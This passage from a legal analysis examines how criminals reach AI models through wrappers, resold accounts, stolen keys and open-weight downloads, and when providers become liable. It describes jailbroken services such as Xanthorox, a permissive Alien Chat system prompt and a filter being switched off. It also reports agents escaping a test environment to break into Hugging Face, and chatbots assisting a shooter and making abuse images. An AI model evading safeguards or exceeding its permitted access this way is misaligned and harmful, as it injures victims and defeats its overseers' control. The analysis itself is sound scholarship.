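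Suppliers that fear penalties may cut off more people than the sanctions target. Cimpanu (2026) reports in *Sanctions force CAs to revoke TLS certs in Iran, Russia* that in 2026 companies that issue the certificates browsers use to verify websites revoked those of government bodies and critical industries in sanctioned countries. The revocations disrupted banks and government networks in Russia and Iran. A bank's customers lose access to its website whether or not they support their government. An AI company that refused every customer in a risky country would likewise reduce its own legal risk, but it would also cut off many people who are not on any sanctions list.

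## How AI models end up inside criminal services

CyberBunker's operators dealt directly with their criminal tenants. The 394 companies whose servers MaxiDed rented out dealt only with its merchants, and probably seldom knew who was using the machines. An AI company can be in either position, or have no contact with the criminal or any intermediary, depending on how the criminal got hold of its model.

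### Four routes to a model

The simplest way to build a criminal service on an AI model is to become a paying customer of a model provider, the company that develops the model and offers access to it. The customer builds a website that runs on the model and sells the service under a new name. Programmers call such a product a wrapper. Most wrappers are legitimate, such as an app that summarises contracts, but victims have sued xAI over a third-party app built on Grok.

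A reseller opens accounts with an AI provider and sells access to them, or shares one account among many buyers, without needing to build anything. Some resellers have the provider's permission, as Microsoft does for OpenAI's models, but this section is about those who break the provider's terms.

A thief needs only an honest customer's API key to use that customer's account. The key is a string of characters the provider uses to identify whose software is calling and whom to bill.

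A criminal can also avoid the provider entirely by downloading an open-weight model and altering it as he likes.

| Route | What the provider can see | Is it paid? | Can it stop the use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paying customer builds a wrapper | The customer's account and every request the wrapper sends, but usually not who is using the wrapper | Yes | Yes, by closing the account, until the customer opens another or switches to a rival's model |
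| A reseller sells on accounts against the terms | The requests, under the reseller's name or an invented one | Usually, but not for free trials | One account at a time |
| Someone uses a stolen key | Requests that appear to come from a genuine customer | It bills the victim, who may dispute the charge | Yes, by cancelling the key, once somebody notices |
| Someone downloads an open-weight model | Nothing, if the model runs on the user's own machine | Usually not | No, though it can decide not to release the next one |

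A provider that sees a request may not recognize its purpose. In September 2025 Google found malware, which it named HONESTCUE, that sends a fixed request to Google's model Gemini and uses the code it gets back to install more malware. According to the February issue of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the request would probably not look malicious to anyone who did not know where it came from. A Chinese hacking group was easier to spot because it used Gemini several days a week and its requests set off Google's safety systems. Gemini refused to make forbidden tools for the group, but it did help build a program for checking code, which a legitimate security company might also have requested.

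### The underground chatbots of 2023

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed count of criminal AI services, but it is now three years out of date. It covers 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums, dating from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to October 2023. The listings included 14 AI services, with names such as WormGPT and FraudGPT. The sellers offered to produce malware, fake websites or phishing emails, which trick people into handing over logins or card numbers.

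The researchers obtained nine of the services, two as free samples and seven by paying. The sellers of WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT took their money and sent nothing. The seller of DarkBERT became suspicious of their questions and refused to deal with them. Counting listings therefore overstates the number of working tools, and some of the sellers' victims were other criminals.

The researchers identified the models behind several of the nine services by reading source code and watching network traffic. Two used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and two used older OpenAI models. A fifth, FreedomGPT, pointed to an altered version of Llama 2, a model Meta had released for download. The sellers' dependence on OpenAI became clear on 4 January 2024, when the company retired two old models and three of the services stopped working. OpenAI was retiring old products, not targeting criminals, and a seller could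 have moved to a newer model. By March only four of the nine services were still available.

The study gives a revenue figure only for WormGPT. Two cryptocurrency addresses received 84 payments worth $28,325 in less than two months. The researchers say the amounts were consistent with the seller's prices, but 57 of the payments averaged $27, and a month's subscription cost €109. Even if every payment was genuine, some buyers apparently received nothing, so we can't tell from the payments how many people obtained a working tool.

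The study also covers 198 free chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two platforms where anyone can build a chatbot on someone else's model. The researchers searched the platforms, discarded projects whose descriptions looked innocent, and sent the rest requests for malicious code, phishing emails and scam pages. They counted a project as capable of a task if any one of three attempts produced something usable, which is a low bar. 184 projects could produce malicious code, but only 31 could produce a phishing page. The FlowGPT projects had an average of about 10,600 uses each, against about 3,800 for a sample of popular ordinary projects. That shows interest, but the counts include curious users as well as criminals.

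These free chatbots ran on models including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI's and Anthropic's customer was the platform, not the person who had built the chatbot. The two companies were in much the same position as Cox towards the subscribers of smaller internet providers that used its network.

The platforms could see more, and the researchers told them what they had found. Poe asked for the names of the projects in November 2023, but FlowGPT did not reply. In March 2024, 87 of the 125 projects on Poe and 63 of the 73 on FlowGPT were still up. A company that has a list of names can no longer say it did not know where to look, though some of the projects may have been fairly harmless, given how the researchers counted them.

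### "Independent" models that were not

Sellers have a reason to hide which model they are selling, because a buyer who learned that a criminal chatbot was really Gemini might go straight to Gemini, or worry that Google was reading his requests. The creator of a service called Xanthorox said he had built his own models, ran them on his own servers and did not depend on OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, according to Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. Google's February report found that Xanthorox relied on commercial models whose safeguards someone had evaded. Gemini was one of them, and stolen API keys helped supply such services, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*.

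Others kept using the WormGPT name after the original seller announced that he was closing because of press attention. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two products sold as WormGPT. One, which appeared on a criminal forum in February, seemed to be a wrapper on Grok, and the other used a model from the French company Mistral, according to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*. Mistral lets anyone download some of its models, so the second seller may not have needed a Mistral account.

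Some sellers teach their customers to use a public model instead of selling a wrapper around one. In June 2026 the FBI seized the infrastructure of a Chinese service that sold an $88 phishing kit. James (2026), in *FBI dismantles Chinese phishing service that coached buyers to generate scam sites*, reported that the seller showed buyers how to make the sites with Gemini. Google would then see only individual users asking for help with a web page. The FBI links the kit to 3.87 million stolen cards, but that figure covers all the cards its customers stole, whether or not they used Gemini.

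### Accounts for resale

The trade in accounts is simpler than the trade in wrappers. In *AI in the underground*, the security company Sophos describes one seller offering API keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and another advertising cheap access to several models. Both sellers were new to the underground markets, but their posts quickly attracted interest and endorsements from other users. Researchers can rarely tell from such an advertisement whether the seller opened the accounts or stole them, so the second and third rows of the table can be hard to distinguish.

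By 2026 this had become a more organised business. The May issue of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes middlemen and automated systems that register accounts in bulk, giving attackers anonymous access to premium models. Some of these operations use free trials and switch to a new account when a trial runs out, so the provider pays for the computing and earns nothing.

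Closing accounts may not achieve much against sellers who can replace them. Google disabled the accounts behind PROMPTSPY, Android malware that used Gemini to operate a victim's phone, but its makers had designed it to accept new keys without being reinstalled. Stopping the supplier of the accounts may work better. In 2023 Microsoft seized the infrastructure of a Vietnamese group that had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts for sale. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* reports that fraudulent sign-ups then fell by about 60 per cent. That figure is the company's own, and the accounts were ordinary Microsoft accounts rather than AI subscriptions.

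A provider that checks who its customers are has a better chance of noticing that fifty of them are the same person.

### Storm-2139

The best-documented case of stolen access is one that Microsoft took to court. In late July 2024 it noticed that someone was using stolen API keys to make images that its rules forbid. The keys belonged to customers of the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft found that the thieves had collected the keys from public websites, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. It is unclear how long the misuse had gone on before Microsoft noticed.

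In December 2024 Microsoft filed suit in a federal court in Virginia against ten unidentified members of a network it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into creators, who wrote the software; providers, who adapted it and supplied it to others at various prices; and users, who made the images. Many of the images were nonconsensual sexual pictures of celebrities.

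Two months later Microsoft asked to name four of the defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) accuses the one in Iran of controlling the network's image-making software and stolen keys. The one in Hong Kong had a version of the software for Google's cloud service and what looked like stolen Google keys, and the other two had access to several companies' models. The members could have carried on elsewhere if Microsoft had blocked them only from its own service.

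Microsoft's complaint relies mainly on anti-hacking law, a copyright statute against breaking digital locks, trademark law and RICO. Microsoft also alleges that each defendant knowingly aided and abetted the others. It says the network made thousands of harmful images, but three of the unnamed users do not seem to have made any. Microsoft sued them too, because using a stolen key is unlawful whatever the user does with it.

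The court issued a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website the network depended on. Some members then posted the names and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers online, and others wrote to the lawyers to blame their associates. In one email, the sender claimed that a single member's system had more than 3,500 users, but this is weak evidence because the sender was trying to shift blame.

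The seizure also produced evidence that helped Microsoft identify the developers. According to slides on the case hosted by the National Conference of State Legislatures, Microsoft replaced 379 stolen keys, told the customers, added new checks for abuse and reported the images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Microsoft says the operation cut off the network's income but does not give the amount. It does not appear to have announced a final judgment or any award of damages.

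Microsoft was the victim in this lawsuit, as WhatsApp was in its case against NSO. But Microsoft's computers also made the images, and a celebrity shown in one of them might see the company as a supplier. Microsoft would answer that it did not know, that the network had to break in, and that it acted when it found out. A provider that noticed the same pattern in July and did nothing could make only the first two arguments, and its claim not to have known would get weaker with each week it waited.

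### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model cannot stop misuse by closing a user's account. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) notes that a developer is less likely to have any oversight of what people do to a model once they have its files. Others can remove its safety training at fairly low cost while keeping most of its abilities. A very large number of people alter models. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them modified versions of earlier ones.

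The chain from a model's developer to a criminal service can be long, as it was with FreedomGPT. Meta released Llama 2, the company Tap offered a version with the restrictions removed, and FreedomGPT's seller charged $10 for a hundred messages with that version. Peoni sold counterfeit notes to a man who resold them, so he was about as far from the final crime as Tap, and Meta is one step further away.

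The lack of records also makes it hard to find out which model a criminal used. In its May report, Google described criminals who had planned a mass attack with a zero-day exploit. Google is confident that they developed the exploit with AI, but does not believe the model was Gemini. It based its conclusion about AI use on the style of the code, which had long explanatory notes and an invented severity score. It is hard to tell from style whether code came from a rival's hosted model or a downloaded one. Williams and her colleagues found that verifiable cases of concrete harm from modified models were "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is so hard to show that a modification caused the harm. The scarcity could also mean that there is little harm.

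### Subscriptions instead of a share of the proceeds

The ransomware developers behind LockBit took 20 per cent of each ransom, but sellers of criminal AI services mostly charge a subscription. EvilTokens, which opened in February 2026, cost $1,500 to join and $500 a month, according to *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026). A customer who stayed for a year would pay about $7,500, however much they stole.

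Charging a subscription is therefore weaker evidence that the seller wanted a particular crime to succeed than taking a percentage of the proceeds. But EvilTokens' price of $500 a month is many times that of an ordinary chatbot, and *Lauria* treats an inflated price as evidence of intent. The comparison with a chatbot is inexact because EvilTokens also supplied phishing pages and tools for getting into email accounts.

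The service's features are more incriminating than its price. Once a customer had broken into an inbox, the service could search it for discussions of wire transfers, identify the organisation's "money movers" and suggest whom to impersonate. An accountant might want a summary of her own emails, but she would not need advice on whom to impersonate.

EvilTokens had customer support, like the ransomware services, and Xanthorox's developer answered questions by email and on public chat apps. In both businesses, the repackager deals with the criminals. The company that supplies the underlying model does not knowingly advise them, but its computers do part of the work every time a customer sends a request. Like a hosting company, it therefore stays involved for as long as the service runs.

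Microsoft links EvilTokens to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes at over 10,000 organisations. This is much better evidence of harm than a count of advertisements, though it does not show how many of those break-ins would have happened without the AI. A Microsoft spokesperson said the service used several models. The company would not name the other providers, but called OpenAI an important partner in shutting it down. Nearly everything known about which models criminals use comes from companies that sell models or security products. Both have some interest in showing that they catch people, and model providers have no interest in publicising abuse they missed.

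### Two arrests

No court appears to have convicted anyone of selling a repackaged AI model to criminals. The EvilTokens investigation has come closest to a prosecution. In September 2026, after Microsoft obtained a US court order against the service, London's Metropolitan Police arrested two men whom Microsoft describes as alleged operators. Police suspect them of money laundering and of making articles for use in fraud. The second offence concerns the tool itself, so prosecutors would not have to prove what each subscriber did with it. When Greig reported the arrests, both men were on bail and police had announced no charges.

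Arrests in Nigeria in December 2025 came about as close. They were linked to RaccoonO365, a phishing service that had added an AI product to help its customers send more emails, but it mainly sold ordinary phishing kits.

Microsoft's lawsuits sometimes lead to prison sentences. In November 2024 it seized 240 web domains from another seller of phishing kits, and in February 2026 an Egyptian court sentenced Abanoub Nady and other members of the group to between two and three years. Microsoft sued Storm-2139 in December 2024, and said in February 2025 that it was preparing to refer the case to prosecutors in the United States and abroad. It also dropped its claims against a person in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible criminal case, but kept the right to sue again. Prosecutors do not appear to have announced any charges.

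## Criminal liability of AI companies and of those who repackage their models

The two men whom London police arrested over EvilTokens allegedly ran the service. The companies whose models it used also contributed, because their computers did some of the work. There is a simple argument that a company in that position is an accomplice:

1. The model provider supplies something that helps criminals.
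2. It knows that some of its buyers are criminals.
3. It takes their money.
4. It could stop.
5. Therefore it is an accomplice to their crimes.

The provider's help is usually easy to prove. When a fraudster asks a hosted model for a convincing email from a bank, the provider's servers write it, and under *Rosemond* even a small act can make someone an accomplice. The developer of an open-weight model does nothing at the time of the fraud, but releasing the files was also an act. The distance between that release and the fraud makes liability harder to establish, since Peoni escaped liability when his counterfeit notes changed hands twice.

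The premise about knowledge is true only in the weak sense that every large provider knows some of its customers are criminals. Google publishes reports about such customers. But an accomplice helps with a particular crime. Mexico lost its case against the gun manufacturers partly because it gave no good reason to think they knew which dealers were breaking the law. The argument sounds convincing because it is easy to miss the shift from "some buyers" in the premise to "this buyer" in the conclusion.

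Taking a fraudster's money proves little about a seller's intent if the fraudster pays the same price as other customers. In *Lauria*, the court treated an inflated price as evidence of intent, and LockBit's developers earned nothing unless a victim paid. An AI provider that charges everyone by the amount of text has no such stake in a fraud, and it earns nothing from someone on a free trial.

The provider can stop a customer only if it hosts the model. Even then, it is not liable just for failing to do so, because *Taamneh* found no general duty to cut off people who misuse a communications service. However, once the provider knows what a customer is doing, each new answer from the hosted model is a fresh act of help, much as each renewal is for a company that rents out servers.

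Even if all four premises are true of one identified customer, the conclusion doesn't follow under the usual American rule, because none of them establishes that the provider meant the crime to succeed. The argument also needs the premise that anyone who knowingly helps a criminal for money when she could refuse must intend the crime. Judges rejected that as a general rule in *Falcone* and *Lauria*, but the *Lauria* court left the question open for serious crimes, and the *Rosemond* court left it open for a gun-shop owner who knows how a buyer will use a gun and does not care.

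In *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?*, Laura Sheppard (2026), a defence specialist who teaches criminal law in California, applies *Lauria* to OpenAI. Sheppard argues that the developers of a lawful product who have no stake in a crime and no desire for it would have much the same defence as Lauria, no matter how foreseeable an occasional tragedy is. That seems right for a company that knows only that some customers will misuse its product, but it is less certain for one that knows a particular customer is committing a serious felony.

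### Creators, operators and integrators

Just Security's guide for lawyers divides AI companies into three groups by what they do. A creator makes a model, choosing its training data and how to refine it. An operator is a creator that also offers the model to users through its own interface, so it can watch and control what happens. An integrator builds someone else's model into its own service, as a bank does when it puts a chatbot on its website. According to the guide, creators and operators risk charges over their own conduct in making a model, and operators and integrators risk accomplice charges over what users do.

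These groups overlap in practice. Someone who removes the safety training from an open-weight model counts as a creator, because the definition includes people who start from an existing model. In the FreedomGPT chain, Meta and Tap were both creators, and FreedomGPT's seller was an integrator. A provider that sells access to an integrator is harder to classify. Like an operator, it sees the requests and can close the account, but it may never deal with the people typing them. A reseller who only passes on logins fits none of the definitions because he has built nothing, but he can still be an accomplice.

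In September 2026 Kash Patel, the FBI director, gave creators some reassurance when he told a congressional hearing that "we can't be punishing people" who lawfully create something that a criminal later changes and distributes. He was answering questions about AI agents that had broken into other companies' systems, but the remark fits developers of open-weight models even better. It describes how the FBI intends to use its resources, and would not stop a state prosecutor from bringing charges.

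### One reseller at four stages

Suppose Owen builds a website called BrightLetter on a hosted model. It writes phishing emails for $80 a month, and he advertises it on a criminal forum. He has told the model provider that BrightLetter helps small shops with their marketing. Owen is an integrator, and his guilt is fairly easy to prove once a customer commits fraud, because he designed and advertised the service for that purpose. The provider's liability depends on what it learns about the service and what it does next.

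At first Owen's requests look like ordinary business letters and no one has complained, so the provider does not know about the fraud. It is not an accomplice, because it cannot intend to further a fraud it is unaware of. It would also be innocent under an offence that requires only knowledge or belief, such as New York's facilitation offence, because it does not believe it is probably helping a criminal.

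Then the provider studies its accounts and estimates that 1 per cent of its 20,000 business accounts belong to fraudsters. It now knows that it has about 200 criminal customers, but not that Owen is one of them. It still has no purpose of furthering fraud, and it treats all customers alike. It is probably innocent in New York too, because any particular customer is 99 per cent likely to be honest.

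English law is less clear at this stage. Section 46 of the Serious Crime Act requires only a belief that one's act will help with some offence. A provider that estimates it has 200 criminal customers may well have that belief if the "act" is running the whole service, but not if each account is a separate act. The provider could also argue that it acted reasonably, which would be easier if it was still looking for those customers than if it had stopped at the estimate. Even so, a company that never made an estimate would be safer than one that did, which gives companies an awkward incentive not to count.

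Next, a bank traces forty phishing emails to BrightLetter and sends copies to the provider. An analyst matches them to Owen's account, but her manager leaves the account open because Owen pays on time. Under the usual purpose rule, the provider is probably still not an accomplice on those facts alone. Prosecutors dropped their case against FedEx, which had allegedly kept shipping for online pharmacies after much more official warnings. But the provider's defence is now far weaker, because fraud can be a serious felony, which makes the question *Lauria* left open matter, and because a jury might infer from months of continued service that the provider was more than indifferent.

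The provider would usually be guilty under an offence based on knowledge or belief. In New York it would be guilty of facilitation once Owen, with its help, became an accomplice to a customer's felony. In England section 45 could apply even if nobody fell for the emails, because the provider believes that fraud will happen and that its service will help. The provider might have a defence if the police had asked it to keep the account open while they identified Owen's customers. German judges could reach the same result under the ordinary law of aiding, since the Federal Court of Justice said in the CyberBunker case that a host who learns of a particular crime and keeps hosting is an accomplice to it.

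The manager's decision can count as the company's. In *New York Central* (1909), which Just Security also discusses, the Supreme Court held that a corporation can be guilty of crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and partly for its benefit. Prosecuting the company would be harder if an automated filter had flagged Owen's account and no employee had read the alert. Prosecutors would probably have to argue wilful blindness, and a backlog of unread alerts is weaker evidence of that than a decision not to let anyone read them.

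Finally, Owen complains that the model keeps refusing to impersonate banks, and he threatens to move to a rival. An account manager who has seen the bank's complaint turns off the filter for him and raises his price by half. The provider is now very likely an accomplice even under the purpose rule, because turning off the filter, like Backpage's rewriting of advertisements, is useful only for the crime. According to Just Security, prosecutors would look for conduct such as configuring a model to bypass safety filters, advising users on producing illegal content and designing features for criminal uses.

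The higher price also gives the provider a stake in Owen's business. Neither a discount that every customer of his size receives nor a general price rise would prove much. New York's facilitation offence would still apply, but it is usually a misdemeanour, whereas conspiring to commit wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison.

### The Alien Chat convictions

In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai sentenced two integrators to prison for producing obscene material for profit, one for four years and the other for 18 months. They had used foreign companies' models to build and run Alien Chat, a companion app in which users talked to invented characters. By the time police arrested them in April 2024, the app had 116,000 registered users, including 24,000 who had paid a total of about 3.63 million yuan ($520,000), according to the legal-technology company HaystackID.

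The main evidence of intent was the system prompt, the standing instructions an integrator gives a model before a user types anything. The developers had written that "explicit sexual content is allowed" and that the model could be "unconstrained by morality, ethics, or law". Investigators also examined 12,495 chat segments from 150 paying users and classified 3,618, or 29 per cent, as obscene. The developers had a review system, but it checked only the characters' background stories, not the conversations.

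Writing these prompts is like turning off the filter for Owen, as the account manager did, because in both cases someone made a model allow what it would otherwise refuse. The prompts are also better evidence than most prosecutors get in cases against suppliers, because they contain direct instructions to the model, whereas MaxiDed's tick-boxes showed only what its merchants would tolerate.

The defence says that the developers wanted livelier conversations that would meet users' emotional needs, and that the underlying models tended to produce explicit replies anyway. It has asked for experiments to test whether the same prompts necessarily lead to pornography. The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court postponed the appeal hearing to wait for expert evidence on this, and the appeal was still undecided in early 2026. Evidence supporting the defence would weaken the claim that the prompts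 caused the content, but it would not explain why the developers wrote prompts that permitted explicit content.

Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, questions punishing the "helpers" when the users face no charges. This objection would be strong in an American accomplice case, because the prosecution must prove that someone else committed a crime, and adults who read sexual text in private usually commit none. But the Shanghai court treated the developers as producers of the material. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, also give providers the responsibilities of content producers. The verdict therefore shows how an integrator can be guilty without being an accomplice, but it offers little guidance on the liability of the companies that made the models.

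### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

Florida's criminal investigation into ChatGPT over a shooting is the closest an American prosecutor has come to treating a model provider as an accomplice. Phoenix Ikner, a student, is accused of killing two people and wounding several others at Florida State University in April 2025. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said that Ikner had asked ChatGPT what gun and ammunition to use and when to go to campus to find more people (NPR, *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*, 2026). Perry (2026), in *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*, reported that Ikner had also asked how many victims it takes to gain media attention.

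Uthmeier opened the criminal investigation in April 2026 and said that if a person had been on the other end of the screen, his prosecutors would be charging that person with murder. But they would have to prove that this person knew what Ikner was planning and meant to help. Sheppard thinks that Ikner had made his intentions clear and that a human giving the same answers would be an accomplice. She argues that software, like an animal or a young child, cannot form a guilty intention. She suggests allowing prosecution for the "functional equivalent" of that intention, where a chatbot has full information about a highly foreseeable crime and helps anyway, but leaves open who would be punished.

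Prosecutors therefore have to find people at OpenAI who were at fault. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) cites the state's law that anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime may be as guilty as the person who commits it. The Attorney General's office demanded OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats and on reporting crimes to the police, organisation charts for three dates, and a list of everyone working on ChatGPT. These documents could show what employees knew about dangerous users in general, but they are less likely to show that anyone knew about Ikner before the shooting.

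Uthmeier said he would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what." The last of these is a question of negligence, which is not enough to make anyone an accomplice. He also spoke of people who knew such events might happen and put profit first. That sounds more like recklessness, the theory prosecutors tried against Ford over the Pinto.

Recklessness might suit a charge over OpenAI's own conduct, but the precedents do not favour prosecutors. The jury acquitted Ford. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber and charged the backup driver, who had been watching a streamed programme. According to Just Security, a developer could face charges if it received repeated, credible warnings of specific and imminent harm and still refused to adopt feasible, widely recognised safeguards. On that view, a general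 warning that some user might someday shoot people would not be enough.

A February 2026 shooting in British Columbia that killed eight people shows more clearly what specific knowledge might look like. OpenAI's systems had flagged the alleged shooter's account months earlier, and employees considered calling the police but decided against it, NPR reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. The company banned the account, but the user opened another. So some employees knew about one worrying person, which no one has shown in Ikner's case, but banning a user is poor evidence of wanting to help that user commit a crime.

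Florida does not appear to have charged OpenAI or anyone who works there. The investigation now also covers the murder of two University of South Florida doctoral students, whose suspected killer had used ChatGPT. It was still under way in September 2026, when Uthmeier was asking what the company's executives had known and intended. He is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a separate civil case.

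Uthmeier has also proposed a new criminal law for companies whose AI products take part in crimes. It would apply to a company with "practical control" over a product's design, training, deployment and safety settings, according to WUWF's *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). Because a company can't be jailed, he said, penalties could include fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of business in the state. No one had drafted the bill by early September, and the legislature would not consider it before March 2027 unless the governor or legislators called a special session.

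If control were enough for liability, the law would no longer require intent. The provider in Owen's case would be liable even at the stage when it knew nothing, unless legislators added a requirement of knowledge or a defence for companies with good safeguards. The law could also cover distributors, so an integrator and the company behind its model might both be liable for the same crime.

### Spreadsheets and ghostwriters

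Some money launderers no doubt keep their accounts in spreadsheets, and the company that makes the spreadsheet program must know this, but nobody would prosecute it. OpenAI's defence in Florida follows the same reasoning. The company calls ChatGPT a "general-purpose tool" that hundreds of millions of people use for legitimate purposes, and says the chatbot gave Ikner factual answers that were widely available online and did not encourage him.

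Uthmeier's answer is that "AI is not a silent tool", because it "picks the hour, chooses the place" and walks someone through the plan, according to MLex's *Tech companies should be liable for chatbot-assisted crimes, Florida AG says* (2026). "Chooses the place" goes further than the questions his office has described, but a chatbot does differ from a spreadsheet. It reads a request in plain English, composes an answer and can refuse, whereas a spreadsheet adds up whatever numbers it receives. If the chatbot runs on the provider's servers, the provider may also have a record of what the criminal said he wanted.

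This difference affects how much the provider helps and how much it could find out, but it doesn't show what the provider wanted. A ghostwriter who drafts an appeal for a fake charity, believing the charity is real, has done most of the work but is innocent. Similarly, BrightLetter's model writes every word of Owen's emails, but the provider knows nothing about the fraud.

The difference matters most after the bank's complaint, because under *Rosemond* knowledge is nearly enough to convict an active participant but may not be enough to convict a shopkeeper. A provider whose computers keep writing phishing emails on request after its staff know what the emails are for looks more like a participant than a shopkeeper does. Its lawyers would reply that the model does the same for everyone, and no court appears to have decided between these views. The spreadsheet comparison fits an open-weight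 model better, because it runs on the criminal's own machine and its developer may never learn what he asked it to do.

### Break-ins by the companies' own agents

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials. OpenAI learned of the break-in days later from Hugging Face. Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed break-ins by their own models (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). OpenAI can't be an accomplice to the Hugging Face break-in because there was no other criminal to help, so prosecutors would have to show that the company itself committed a crime. The federal anti-hacking law refers repeatedly to knowing or intentional conduct, and Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, thinks an agent's intentions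 would be hard to attribute to the company. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, says there are statutes that could cover reckless testing. Civil claimants have moved faster. On 29 September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*). It relies on a state rule, in force since January, that bars companies from arguing in their defence that their AI acted on its own. OpenAI rejects the claim as baseless. California's attorney general sued separately in November for public nuisance and unfair competition, alleging that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). The state rule removes one defence, but the nonprofit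 still alleges that OpenAI acted "knowingly", so the nonprofit's most useful evidence could be any incidents that OpenAI knew about before July.

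## Civil claims against AI companies for what resold models do

Florida prosecutors are looking for people at OpenAI who knew what a gunman planned. Someone suing for damages can often win without proving such knowledge, because a civil claim may rest on carelessness or a badly designed product. Most of the American suits so far concern Grok, xAI's model, and one of them began with an app that another party allegedly built on it.

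### An app said to run on Grok

In December 2025 a Tennessee teenager, called Jane Doe 1 in the court papers, learned from an anonymous Instagram message that someone she knew was sharing sexual images of her. He had made them from ordinary photographs, including one from her school's homecoming. He had done the same to at least 18 other girls, and police arrested him later that month. He made the images with an app on his phone, not with the Grok chatbot or Elon Musk's social network X, according to WPLN.

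On 16 March 2026 she and two other Tennessee girls sued xAI in a federal court in California. Their *Class Action Complaint* (Martin, Chalos and colleagues, 2026) contains thirteen claims. In three, the girls accuse xAI of producing, distributing and possessing child sexual abuse material, under Masha's Law, which lets a victim claim $150,000 without proving the amount of her loss. In a fourth, they accuse it of profiting from sex trafficking. The others include negligence, defective design, public nuisance and commercial use of the girls' likenesses.

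The plaintiffs did not name the app, so they argued from how the business works. A company that wants to keep its model private will not risk a leak by giving copies to app makers, so it sells them access to a hosted model. In January 2026 xAI announced such a service for Grok's image tools and listed customers such as HeyGen and Invideo. The plaintiffs therefore allege that whenever someone uses an app built on Grok, xAI's servers make the picture, store it and send it out. The original photograph was innocent, and the picture became illegal only on xAI's computers. On this account xAI is the principal offender, as the maker of WebWatcher may have been in *Luis v. Zang*, and the app's maker was a "cut-out or middleman" that let xAI make money while avoiding blame.

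The plaintiffs allege much of this "on information and belief", meaning they believe it is true but cannot yet prove it. The technical allegations are probably true of any hosted model. The allegations about motive are much weaker, because companies have ordinary commercial reasons to sell access to their models and the plaintiffs describe no dealings between xAI and this app's maker.

The three claims over abuse images also require xAI to have acted knowingly, but perhaps nobody there ever saw the pictures. The plaintiffs argue that no one can build an image model that makes sexual pictures of adults and reliably refuses to make them of children, so xAI knew what would follow when it allowed the adult pictures. If that is true, xAI should have expected such images, which helps a negligence claim but does not show that anyone knew about these particular ones. A newer class action may come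 closer to showing knowledge, because it alleges that xAI uses Grok's abusive images to train the model, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*.

In July 2026 the plaintiffs changed their account of the app and said that it relied on tools from Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). Stable Diffusion is open-weight, so the argument about servers may not work against the new defendant. The plaintiffs instead accuse Stability AI of releasing an unsafe product. They allege that it trained the first version on data containing abuse images, strengthened the safeguards in version 2, and weakened them again when users complained, according to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*. Stability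 AI told NPR that any suggestion that safety was not a top priority was "categorically wrong".

It is unclear from news reports whether the three girls still also blame Grok. Their lawyers at Lieff Cabraser now propose one class for people whose childhood photographs were altered with Grok and another for apps built on Stability AI's models. The girls' case no longer seems to be an example of the middleman theory.

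Two new plaintiffs say that men used Grok itself on their childhood photographs. One man allegedly made about 7,000 images from a single picture. According to the plaintiffs, xAI sent the national centre for missing and exploited children one report about him, left out the generated images and his internet address, and did not respond when investigators asked for the address. They also say that the centre found 90 per cent of xAI's reports unusable for similar reasons, which makes the 70,000 reports xAI has boasted of less impressive. One of the thirteen claims is that xAI broke the reporting law, but this is harder to argue because, as the centre has complained, the law does not require companies to include enough information to act on.

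### xAI's answers so far

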